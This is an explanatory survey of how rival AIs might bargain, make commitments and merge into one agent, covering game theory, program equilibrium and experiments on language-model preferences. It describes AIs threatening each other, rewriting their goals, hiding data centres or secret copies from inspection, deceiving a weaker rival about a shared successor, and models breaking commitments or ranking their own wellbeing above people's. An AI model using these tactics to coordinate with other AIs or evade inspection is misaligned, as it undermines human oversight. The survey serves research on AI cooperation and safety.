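Both bargaining formulas give an AI more if it can do more damage. In the example where peace saves 20 units, the paperclip AI gets 58 and the thumbtack AI gets 42. Suppose the thumbtack AI builds a weapon that would destroy another 20 units of what the paperclip AI could expect from a war. The disagreement point becomes 28 and 32, and peace now saves 40 units. An equal split of that saving gives the paperclip AI 48 units and the thumbtack AI 52. The thumbtack AI has gained ten units without using the weapon, so it would be willing to spend up to ten building it.

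If the paperclip AI builds the same weapon, the disagreement point falls to 28 and 12, and the deal returns to 58 and 42. Both AIs are then worse off by the resources they used preparing to negotiate.

The AIs could try to bargain on the basis of what each could build, so that neither had to build it. They would then need to agree on those capabilities, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its own. An AI that expected to meet a rival one day might also start building long before there was anyone to bargain with.

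Another possible defence is to ignore threats. If a rival knew that the paperclip AI would disregard any damage done only to get a better deal, the rival would gain nothing by preparing to do it. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a threat. A weapon that destroys paperclip factories can be used for war or extortion, and two AIs could honestly disagree about which it was for.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) that an AI might change its goals, by rewriting its utility function, to become better at bargaining, making threats and resisting blackmail. This would work only if others could see at least part of the new function.

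In the original example, the thumbtack AI could rewrite itself to treat anything less than 50 units as worthless. The paperclip AI would then do better by giving it 50 than by fighting, since it would keep 50 and could expect only 48 from war. But if the paperclip AI had already rewritten itself to refuse anything below 55, no peaceful division would satisfy both. To merge, the AIs would also have to decide whether to honour the goals they started with or the ones they adopted for the negotiation.

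### Racing to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window will win, because the other can then only swerve or crash. If both drivers throw out their steering wheels at once, they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that AIs could end up in a similar contest. An AI that chooses every action by its consequences will give way to a rival that has already bound itself, so each wants to bind itself first. Being first means committing before learning of the rival's commitment, whatever the dates, because an AI that has learned of it has to adapt to it. An AI may therefore prefer to commit while it still knows little about its rival, and many of these early commitments could be bad ones.

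In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each think about game theory for a while and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand beyond Nash's solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, these commitments lock them into war. With the two ores, the thumbtack AI would insist on 100 thumbtacks and the paperclip AI on 80 paperclips, and they could not have both, even though each would have been trying only to protect itself.

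Yudkowsky thinks rational agents could avoid this. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide and will get nothing if they disagree. One demands $6, but the other thinks $5 each is fair. The second agent can accept with a probability slightly below five sixths, so they will usually still reach a deal. The first then expects slightly less than $5 on average, so it gains nothing by demanding $6, however early it commits to the demand.

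The method works less well when the disagreement about fairness is sincere. An agent that believes it deserves $6 may keep asking for $6, in which case about one negotiation in six will fail. A merger between the last two AIs would happen only once, so a one-in-six chance of failure would be a serious risk. Dai doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. Dai had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and thought others had got stuck at about the same place.

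In April 2025 a LessWrong post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence), proposed a way to limit the damage when two sides make incompatible demands. Each side commits to a share of a pie before it looks at the other's commitment. If the demands add up to more than the whole pie, each side destroys some of the other's share, and then a little more because its own share has been damaged. Two demands for 51% would leave each side with 47%, so a small excess does little harm. Larger excesses do more. By the same calculation, two demands for 60% would leave each side with 20%, and two demands for two thirds would leave both with nothing.

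A few days later, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An AI could make an exception and give in to any rival that committed itself without knowing about the exception. If AIs make such exceptions, rivals again gain by committing hastily, and the race may return. The exception still looks harmless, because a rival that did not know about it could not have been trying to exploit it.

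Kokotajlo later became somewhat more hopeful and expected truly rational AIs to handle these situations better than humans do. He still worried that AIs might make binding commitments before they are wise enough to choose well, or inherit bad commitments from the people who built them.

### Different ideas of what is fair

Companies could unintentionally cause this kind of conflict by separately training AIs with different ideas of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two players who each choose a composer and both get nothing if their choices differ. They can also agree to follow a coin toss.

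| Agreement | Payoffs | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 and 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin | 3 and 1.5 on average | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A player that wants the largest total payoff chooses Bach, one that wants the worse-off player to get as much as possible chooses Stravinsky, and one that follows Nash's rule tosses the coin. Each principle is reasonable, but players that follow different ones can end up with nothing.

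Stastny and colleagues then tested learning programs in a repeated version of this game and in a grid world where two players collect coins. In the grid world, the players earn the most in total by always collecting certain coins together, but one of them benefits more. A player that cares about equality will want the one that benefits less to sometimes have a coin of its own as compensation. Programs that learned to cooperate in simpler games often failed to cooperate here when they followed different principles of fairness. Programs that could switch between several principles cooperated significantly more.

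Flexibility also makes a program easier to exploit. If one player will accept any of three principles and the other accepts only its favourite, the inflexible player gets its way. If both become inflexible for this reason, they fail to agree. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off as fundamental. Their programs were very simple. Superintelligences could at least discuss which principle to use, but each would still have a reason to defend the one that favoured it.

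Making AIs serve their owners faithfully would not remove the danger of conflict. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton and colleagues, 2022) argues that AIs might not avoid conflicts that are costly even by their own standards. A companion article from the Center on Long-Term Risk, *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), argues that an AI trying to do what its overseers want could still enter a conflict they would not endorse. It might be bad at cooperating or misunderstand what they want from a bargain. An AI that bound itself to its owner's first rough idea of fairness could fail in both ways.

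### Making failure less costly

Two AIs that cannot agree on the weights might still agree to make a failed negotiation less destructive. One way is to adopt a *surrogate goal*, which redirects threats towards something harmless. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI gives her what she wants. Bob can make his AI care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as it does about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the AI refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

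Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether the models responded to both alike. Instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much less well than giving it extra training on examples or using a three-step procedure. In that procedure, the model detects a threat to burn money, translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and responds to the translation in a separate conversation that does not mention surrogate goals. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects on the models' other behaviour.

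These results show that developers can produce the required behaviour in fairly simple cases, though the extra training used GPT-3.5, a very old model by 2026. In a real negotiation, Alice would also have to believe that Bob's AI cared equally about both threats. And a surrogate goal protects Bob only from the damage, leaving Alice as likely as before to get what she wants.

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call a *safe Pareto improvement*. The parties agree to replace a dangerous game with a safer one in which they have the same reasons to act as before, but every outcome is at least as good for everyone. They don't have to agree on who would have won the original game.

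*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains this with a version of Chicken. The table gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

| Players' choices | Original game | Safer game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
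| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, which halves every difference between outcomes. A player that maximises expected utility should therefore find each risk exactly as attractive as before. Daring is no more tempting, even though a crash is now much less harmful, because the possible gain from daring has also halved.

The players choose "dare" or "swerve" only as labels, and have already committed to real actions that produce the new payoffs. The second player also has a third option, conceding, which it would never choose in the original game and which leads to payoffs of 8 and 0 if the first player dares. When the first player chooses the label "dare" and the second chooses "swerve", the second actually concedes and the first pays it 3, which gives them 5 and 3. If both choose "dare", they pick at random between crashing and both swerving,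 with a five-in-twelve chance of a crash.

Two AIs could use the same idea before negotiating a merger. They might agree that if the talks failed, they would hold a limited contest with the same outcomes as an all-out war but less destruction. An AI that expected to win the war should expect to win the contest too. The argument assumes that the AIs would treat the contest and the war alike, which seems reasonable for expected-utility maximisers but is not certain.

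Sauerberg and Oesterheld recently found that safe Pareto improvements exist in many more situations if the parties can also destroy some of their own wealth, pay each other, or trade with an outsider. In randomly generated games, these options made such improvements substantially more common and more valuable, and payments between the parties were especially useful. If the parties can sell an outsider a financial contract whose value depends on the game's result, a safe improvement exists in almost any game where one side's gain is not always the other's loss, but two AIs that controlled everything between them would have no outsider to sell to.

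All these methods require the parties to bind themselves before they play. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that the parties can verify afterwards, which is easier than proving in advance how an AI will behave. Such commitments may be enough for AIs that will have to deal with each other again, but they give little protection against a rival that would break its promise to win everything.

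## Whether a merger could be checked and enforced

Two AIs that have agreed on terms may still be unable to rely on them. As the earlier 60–40 example showed, drawing lots can't replace a war if the loser can still attack. Suppose A has a 90% chance of winning a war against B and the same chance of winning the draw. If A attacks after losing the draw, B survives only by winning both, so its chance of survival falls from 10% to 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and its chance of defeat rises from 90% to 99%.

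B would do better to fight straight away. If the two are competing for 100 units and each would use up 5 in a war, B can expect 5 units from fighting immediately, 10 from drawing lots if A respects the result, and only half a unit if A ignores the result when it loses. B therefore refuses to draw lots, and the two AIs lose 10 units in a war that a binding agreement would have prevented.

Dai used a version of this example in 2019 and noted that A could not solve the problem by paying B to surrender, because A could take the payment back once it had taken over. Between two people, a court might prevent this. Dai hoped that joint construction could let AIs enforce a deal without a third party, though they would still have to bargain over the terms.

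### Building the new agent together

Under the procedure Dai adapted from Freeman, the AIs would first agree on a program, then build a machine to run it at a site both could inspect. Each would check the hardware and code before handing over its resources and shutting down. If the AIs were in different galaxies, even getting inspectors to the site could take millions of years.

The handover is risky because one AI might transfer its resources while the other keeps its own. A commenter under Dai's 2009 post compared this to two people on the telephone who agree to hang up on the count of three. Dai's answer was to program the new agent to pursue the compromise only if both AIs transfer their resources. If only one does, the agent does exactly what that AI would have done, so an AI that goes first should lose nothing if the other backs out.

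Other commenters turned the idea into a formal game, which a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs can illustrate:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2 each | A 0, B 3 |
| A defects | A 3, B 0 | 1 each |

If the AIs choose their own moves, both defect and get 1 each. In the merger game, each AI instead names a joint plan and a fallback for itself. If they name the same plan, the new agent carries it out; otherwise, each AI follows its own fallback.

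Suppose A and B both name "we both cooperate" as the plan and "I defect" as the fallback. They get 2 each. If B names a different plan, A defects, and B gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing its choice.

The commenters concluded that AIs can sustain any outcome in this way as long as each gets at least what it could guarantee itself without the other's help, which in this game is 1. The plan can include a lottery. If the new agent tosses a coin to choose between mutual cooperation and letting A defect while B cooperates, A gets 2.5 on average and B gets 1. The AIs could enforce that deal as easily as equal payoffs from mutual cooperation, so they would still have to bargain over which one to adopt.

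### Programs that read each other

Dai conjectured that AIs able to merge could enforce the same agreements as AIs able to read each other's source code. Tennenholtz had already analysed code-reading in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In his model, each player submits a program, and a computer runs both. Each program can read the other's code before choosing a move.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and earn 2 each, while a player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1. Neither player can do better by submitting a different program, so this is a *program equilibrium*. Tennenholtz extended the result to other games, showing that programs can sustain any achievable result that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold it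 to. Dai's commenters later found essentially the same limit.

The commenters also worked out how two programs could draw lots without a referee. Each player adds a randomly chosen 0 or 1 to its program, and the programs add the two numbers. An even total selects one outcome and an odd total the other. A player who chooses at random knows that the other cannot shift the odds. But a player who sees the other's number before choosing can decide the result, so the players have to lock in both numbers before revealing either. The commenters used this method to show that code-reading and merging could enforce the same outcomes, at least in two-player games.

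Requiring identical programs is very restrictive. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a program that defects against a copy of itself whose code differs only by a comment, which has no effect on what the copy does.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced the comparison with a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under the theorem, if a system of axioms can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S.

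Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If there were a proof of it, each FairBot would find that proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a proof therefore exists, so both FairBots find it and cooperate. This works even if the two FairBots use different programming languages. As long as its axioms are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

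Small differences in design can still prevent mutual cooperation. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied a game between two programs. The first defects unless it can prove its opponent will cooperate, and the second cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the first program produces the second, and the researchers used this symmetry to prove that the two must make opposite moves. Since the first program never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects, while the second cooperates and gets nothing.

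Formal proofs are also hard to obtain for programs that nobody designed with proofs in mind. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, calls formal verification of a general program written by an opponent "hopeless in practice". In a 2013 tournament that let programs read each other's code, the three highest-scoring entries ignored their opponents' code and played at random. A program could instead run its opponent's program to see what it does, but two programs that simulate each other could run forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoided this by having a program occasionally cooperate without checking, the same method described earlier for programs that disclose secrets.

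### Experiments with language models

Language models can judge code without proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave twelve models the code of 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. Newer models would probably do better, but these programs were short, and nobody had written them to fool a reader.

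In a second experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Ten times per run, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players collect coins on a grid. Agents instructed to deceive when it helped them wrote more programs designed to exploit or mislead an opponent, but they did not earn much more than their opponents.

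The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round. Later, the agents mainly adapted to what their opponents had done. Players who meet repeatedly can punish defection without reading any code, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that code-reading made cooperation possible.

Glass tested agreements written in ordinary English. Each player has a document that describes how it would decide whether to share a sum equally with the other player or keep it all. A language model reads both documents and makes one player's choice by following that player's document. In a tournament of nine strategies, the highest-scoring strategy shared with players who would share with it. The strategy that always kept everything came last, because only the strategy that always shared would share with it.

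*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like a merger. Six language models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best individually by defecting but the group does better if everyone cooperates. In one version, the players could hand their decisions to a mediator. Each model proposed a mediator, the models voted on the proposals, and everyone could read the winning mediator's full plan. A mediator could, for example, cooperate if both players delegated to it and defect if only one did, much like the plan and fallback in Dai's merger game.

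On a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 7% with no help, 70% with a mediator, and 80% when they could sign contracts with enforceable payments. When the researchers simulated more successful models gradually replacing less successful ones, payoffs rose to almost 100% with both methods.

*When Agents Lie* (2026) found that language models often broke their stated commitments in repeated games when nothing enforced them. A Llama model broke about 10% of its commitments in a game about overusing a shared resource but 99% in a game about avoiding a crowded bar. A GPT model broke 74% in the first game and 49% in the second. A rival that saw one of these models keep its word in one game would have learned little about whether it would do so in another.

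None of these experiments tests whether AIs could enforce a merger by themselves. The researchers ran the programs, carried out the mediator's plan and enforced the contracts. No player could show its opponent one program and secretly run another. Players who delegated to a mediator gave up control of only a single move, while a merging AI would give up all control.

Rival AIs might also have to decide with much less information. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight short programs that had only partial information about one another. They measured transparency from 0, where a program has no information about its opponent, to 1, where it can identify its opponent exactly. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with at full transparency. In one set of simulations, where programs required 80% confidence, all of them defected at a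 transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48.

Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency. An AI considering a merger might need nearly as much certainty. In the earlier example, an AI that could make 97 paperclips a year by trading and 100 by merging needed to be more than 97% sure that the new agent would work.

### Handing over control gradually

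Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues are more hopeful in *AI 2027* (2025). Their appendix on coordination technology describes two sides designing a new superintelligence that either pursues a compromise between their interests or always obeys a treaty. The new AI gradually replaces the AIs on both sides, and each side checks that the other is keeping up. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as all of its adversary's.

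This is a strong deterrent if the two sides start out equal, but a weaker one if one side is much stronger. Suppose strength depends only on how much infrastructure each side controls. The table lists A's remaining strength if it breaks the agreement, and then the combined strength of B and the new agent.

| Share that both have handed over | A and B start with 50 units each | A starts with 90 units and B with 10 |
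|---|---|---|
| None | 50 against 50 | 90 against 10 |
| 30% | 35 against 65 | 63 against 37 |
| 60% | 20 against 80 | 36 against 64 |

If A starts with 90 units and B with 10, A remains stronger than B and the new agent combined until both sides have handed over about 44% of their units. B could protect itself by asking A to go first. Once A has handed over 40 units, its remaining 50 only match the new agent's 40 plus B's 10, so B can begin its own transfer with less fear of an attack. Until that point, A could overpower a faulty new agent, so going first need not be reckless for A.

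Some things are hard to hand over in parts. A commenter on Dai's 2009 post mentioned privileges and obligations that involve outsiders. For example, a government that has promised to support A might refuse to support the new agent. B would also have to worry about anyone still loyal to A after A shut down.

### Hidden copies and control of the hardware

The new agent can respond to a broken promise only if it knows the promise was broken. Suppose A and B have 50 units of resources each, and the agreement gives each of their goals half of what the new agent controls. If A secretly keeps 5 units, the new agent receives 95 and gives each goal 47.5. Including those 5 units, A's goal gets 52.5, 2.5 more than if A had been honest.

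The founders could discourage this with a penalty. If the new agent found the hidden 5 units, it could take them and half of A's share, leaving A's goal with 23.75. Hiding them would then be worthwhile only if the chance of discovery was below about 9%. But if B's goal gained whatever A's lost, B would have a reason to plant false evidence of a hidden reserve.

Kokotajlo and colleagues expect that both sides could hide data centres. They argue that hiding them would still be extremely risky, because once the new AI ran most of a country's infrastructure, it would have to find and expose that country's hidden sites. In another appendix, they estimate that a secret cluster with 5% of a side's former computing power could do research only about 5% as fast, so it would struggle to catch up with large data centres that were still running. They are less confident about an agreement to switch off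 all AI chips, because small secret clusters would then have no large competitors, and the side that was better at smuggling and spying would gain an advantage in the long run.

A hidden copy of an AI could be much harder to find than a hidden data centre, because the copy is only data and uses no power for computing until someone runs it. One commenter on Dai's 2019 post argued that AIs might find cooperation harder than humans do for this reason. A person who breaks an agreement has a body that the authorities can find, but software can copy itself anywhere in the world. A copy would need computers and other resources before it could do much harm, and the merged agent would control most of them. But the copy could wait for a war or an accident that weakened the merged agent. An inspection could not easily prove that no copy existed.

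Each AI also needs to know that a machine is running the program it has inspected. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a system in which both sides register their advanced AI chips. A secure box would enclose each chip with a device that checks whether its computations comply with the agreement. The two sides would design the devices together, supervise their installation and send inspectors to look for tampering. The AIs in the scenario are confident that this could work between the United States and China. The system would require access to both sides' data centres, so as long as humans control those buildings, AIs could not set it up without human help or a very elaborate deception.

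### Whether the new agent would keep to the agreement

Honest founders could still build an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume someone has already solved this problem. They argue that if developers can make a superintelligence follow a written specification, the developers can also make it follow a treaty.

In *AI 2027*, the leading American AI takes about a month to build a successor that will serve its interests. Gatlen, in a response to the scenario, doubts that AIs would solve this problem so quickly. Gatlen's intuitive guess is that the AI would have a 7.4% chance of aligning the successor well enough in that time, and a 21.3% chance of believing that it had. On those figures, an AI that thought it had succeeded would be wrong about two times in three. Though only guesses, they illustrate why an AI might hesitate to give up everything to a successor, even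 one it had designed alone.

A merger adds the problem that one designer may be much less capable than the other. Gatlen asks how the Chinese AI could tell whether a far more capable American AI was deceiving it about their shared successor. The weaker AI would want better terms to make up for this risk, and the stronger one might refuse. Gatlen compares this to the market for used cars, where buyers who cannot recognise a bad car will not pay full price for a good one.

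In the earlier war over 100 units, the paperclip AI could expect 48 units from fighting and the thumbtack AI 32. Suppose the thumbtack AI thinks there is a 30% chance that the new agent will secretly work only for paperclips. It then needs a promise of about 46 units to make merging as good as fighting, since 70% of 46 is about 32. An honest paperclip AI could offer up to 52 and still keep the 48 it expects from fighting. But if the thumbtack AI's suspicion rises above about 38%, even 52 units is not enough, and no division satisfies both. A more generous offer doesn't reduce the suspicion, because a dishonest paperclip AI could promise anything.

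Proofs might let a weaker AI check a merger with a stronger one. Duclaux and colleagues had AI agents write most of their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They did not have to trust the agents, because an error would have failed the check. Similarly, the stronger AI could supply a proof that the new agent will follow the agreement, and the weaker AI could check it even if it could not have found the proof itself.

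The weaker AI would still have to understand exactly what the proof established. Duclaux and colleagues needed about 159,000 lines of Lean to formalise their theory and prove results about short programs with two possible moves. They acknowledge a large gap between such programs and neural networks. To prove that a neural network will divide a galaxy's resources fairly between paperclips and thumbtacks, the founders would first need a mathematical definition of fairness that covered every situation the agent might meet. A proof about the program would also not show whether someone had tampered with the hardware.

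Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer a simpler deal in which a lottery decides which of them is deleted. In Gatlen's example, a war has a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving only the American AI and a 10% chance of leaving only the Chinese one. A lottery that gave the American AI an 80% chance of survival and the Chinese AI a 20% chance would double each one's chance, and neither would have to trust a new agent. But Gatlen points out that they would need a way to make sure the loser was deleted. If the American AI appeared to delete itself, its rival would still have to be sure that it had not left a copy elsewhere.

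## Whether present AI systems have goals that could be merged

A paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI each have a definite goal, so there are two goals to combine in a compromise agent. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large language models, neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to produce answers that people approve of. Developers do not give them a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* concludes that saying AIs could merge their utility functions is not much better than saying humans could merge theirs.

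### Networks without utility functions

Dai's 2019 post used utility functions only as an example. One of Dai's two replies to this objection was that AIs might isolate the parts of their networks that encode what they value. Without turning those parts into a formula, they could run both on any situation and build an agent that looks for situations with a high weighted average score. A commenter under *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* similarly suggested code that gets a score from each network and adds the results.

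This could work without anyone understanding how either network arrived at its scores, but the founders would still have to put the scores on a common scale. Another problem is that an agent searching for the highest possible score will tend to find situations that a network scores wrongly. A network that had learned to recognise paperclips from photographs might score a good photograph of a paperclip as highly as a real one, and photographs may be easier to make. Dai added that the AIs would probably have to look inside each other's networks to bargain over the weights.

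Dai also replied that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and build a successor whose values were a compromise between theirs. The nearest human equivalent Dai could think of was having and raising children together. Parents do this without writing down everything they care about, but they have little control over what their children end up wanting. AIs that wanted more control would need a way to describe the compromise in order to check whether the new agent would follow it.

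### Fitting a utility function to a language model

A system can behave as if it had a utility function even if nobody wrote one into it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then made each model choose between two outcomes at a time, and repeated each question with the order swapped.

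From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome. Because a model may answer the same question differently at different times, they treated each utility as a bell curve with an average and a spread. The further apart two averages are, compared with the spreads, the more reliably the model should choose the outcome with the higher average. It should do so about 84% of the time if the gap between the averages equals the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities.

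A utility function cannot describe a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues found such cycles in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random between each pair.

A weighted sum depends on how much better one outcome is than another, not only on how they rank. The researchers therefore asked models about gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100. As models became more capable, the value they placed on a gamble moved closer to the average value of its possible results, which Harsanyi's theorem requires it to equal. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option with their highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

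The most direct evidence for Dai's idea of isolating values comes from the networks' internal activity. The researchers trained a simple formula to predict a model's utilities from this activity while the model processed a description of an outcome. In larger models this worked almost as well as estimating the utilities from the choices themselves, so information about what a model will choose is fairly accessible inside it. But predicting choices from a network's activity is much easier than cutting out the part responsible and running it alone.

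Larger models also had more similar utilities, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training data. Two AIs that wanted exactly the same outcomes would not need a compromise, but AIs can describe their preferences in the same way and still conflict. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and two AIs that each put themselves first would give the same answer while competing for the same computers. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* similarly points out that humans have even more in common with one another than AIs with similar training do, and still do not cooperate perfectly.

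### How stable the preferences are

The result depends partly on how researchers ask. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models opinion questions with four possible answers. Sometimes they listed the answers in reverse order, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. The researchers also report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* did not hold up when a model could answer that it was indifferent. A model that must choose A or B can appear to have a firm preference when it has only a very slight one.

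The order in which two options are presented can strongly affect which one a model chooses. *Utility Engineering* averages over both orders, which keeps a tendency to choose option A from distorting the ranking but also makes that tendency harder to see. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) asked 30 models to choose between a short-term and a long-term reward. In the worst cases, a model gave the same answer less than 10% of the time when the two options were swapped. Changing the description of the person making the decision shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others.

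In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 of the *Utility Engineering* outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Versions of an outcome about freedom of speech, for example, might range from a minor concession to full legal protection. They compared all seven versions with 30 unrelated outcomes. A model with coherent values should choose a stronger version over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a weaker one.

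On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences kept the right order throughout. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 80.1% when it could reason before answering. The full-sized GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% without reasoning and 58.6% with it, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher in both cases. Reasoning also improved the scores of Mini and the still smaller Nano, but it lowered GLM-4.5's.

The test is strict, since a model fails a sequence if it chooses the fourth version 10 times out of 20 and the fifth only 9 times. A flat sequence passes, which may have helped Opus 4.6, whose choices changed little from one version to the next. Most sequences did rise overall. When Ajayi and colleagues had the models compare two versions of the same outcome directly, the models chose the stronger one about 97% of the time, but they did not consistently follow that ranking when comparing each version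 with something else.

A merger depends on these comparisons between unlike things. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) studied how they change with the task a model is doing. Five models chose between outcomes with no other task, and also while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. For example, a cure for Alzheimer's disease still ranked above a small debt when the models were writing a Reddit post.

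The rates at which the models would trade one outcome for another were much less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. The amount of money the models treated as equivalent to saving a life varied by a factor of 1.89. For six of the study's seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there while it was writing school essays. In the neutral, Reddit and news settings, it did so for none.

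If two founders based a merged agent on rates measured while both AIs were writing news articles, they could get a noticeably different agent than if they had used rates measured during school essays, and neither set of rates is obviously the real one. Asking the AIs without any task does not give a neutral average, because the answers in that setting often differed from the rest more than most settings' answers did. Trhlik and colleagues did not determine whether the models' preferences had changed or whether the models were writing what they expected readers of each format to want. In the second case, an AI might still have stable goals, but a rival would find them difficult to measure.

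One possible explanation is that a model has several sets of preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that several hidden rankings predict a model's choices better than a single ranking does. A model like this would resemble the coalitions Ngo describes. Before two such models could merge, someone would have to decide which of each model's rankings to include in the bargaining.

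### Whether models act on their preferences

A model that chooses A over B in a questionnaire faces no consequences for its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models do the tasks they chose. The models chose a shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They preferred explaining concepts to recommending products, and technical work to real estate. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Several models strongly favoured the option in a particular position, a bias the researchers corrected for statistically.

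These are real choices, and different models often made similar ones. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.79 for kinds of question and between 0.5 and 0.6 for kinds of work. But a preference for explaining concepts does not determine what a compromise agent should do with a planet. To merge, the founders would need preferences about the state of the world, like those in *Utility Engineering*, that also affect what they do.

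In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' preferences act as incentives. They estimated seven models' preferences over outcomes such as political policies and saving people of different nationalities. The estimates correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese text. The prompts described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Other language models compared pairs of the resulting texts without being told what the sponsor had promised.

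| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the work in the first condition |
|---|---|
| The sponsor will fund an outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| The prompt urges the model to make a special effort, or does not | 76.8% |
| The prompt calls the model "world-class", or only "skilled" | 61.2% |
| The sponsor will fund something harmful, or no cause is mentioned | 40.5% |

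The models could produce better work when the prompt urged them to, but the chance to bring about an outcome they ranked highly made no detectable difference. They might have recognised that the sponsor was fictional, but the harmful causes were equally fictional and did make their work worse. Developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so the worse work may come from this training rather than a wish to prevent the harm.

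Zhou and Ackerman's result makes it harder to apply the merger argument to present models, because the argument assumes that a paperclip AI hands over resources to get more paperclips. A model that ranks paperclips above thumbtacks but makes no extra effort to produce them has no obvious reason to give anything up for them. Zhou and Ackerman tested writing tasks, not long projects in which an AI controls money or computers, so their result does not rule out stronger motives in other settings.

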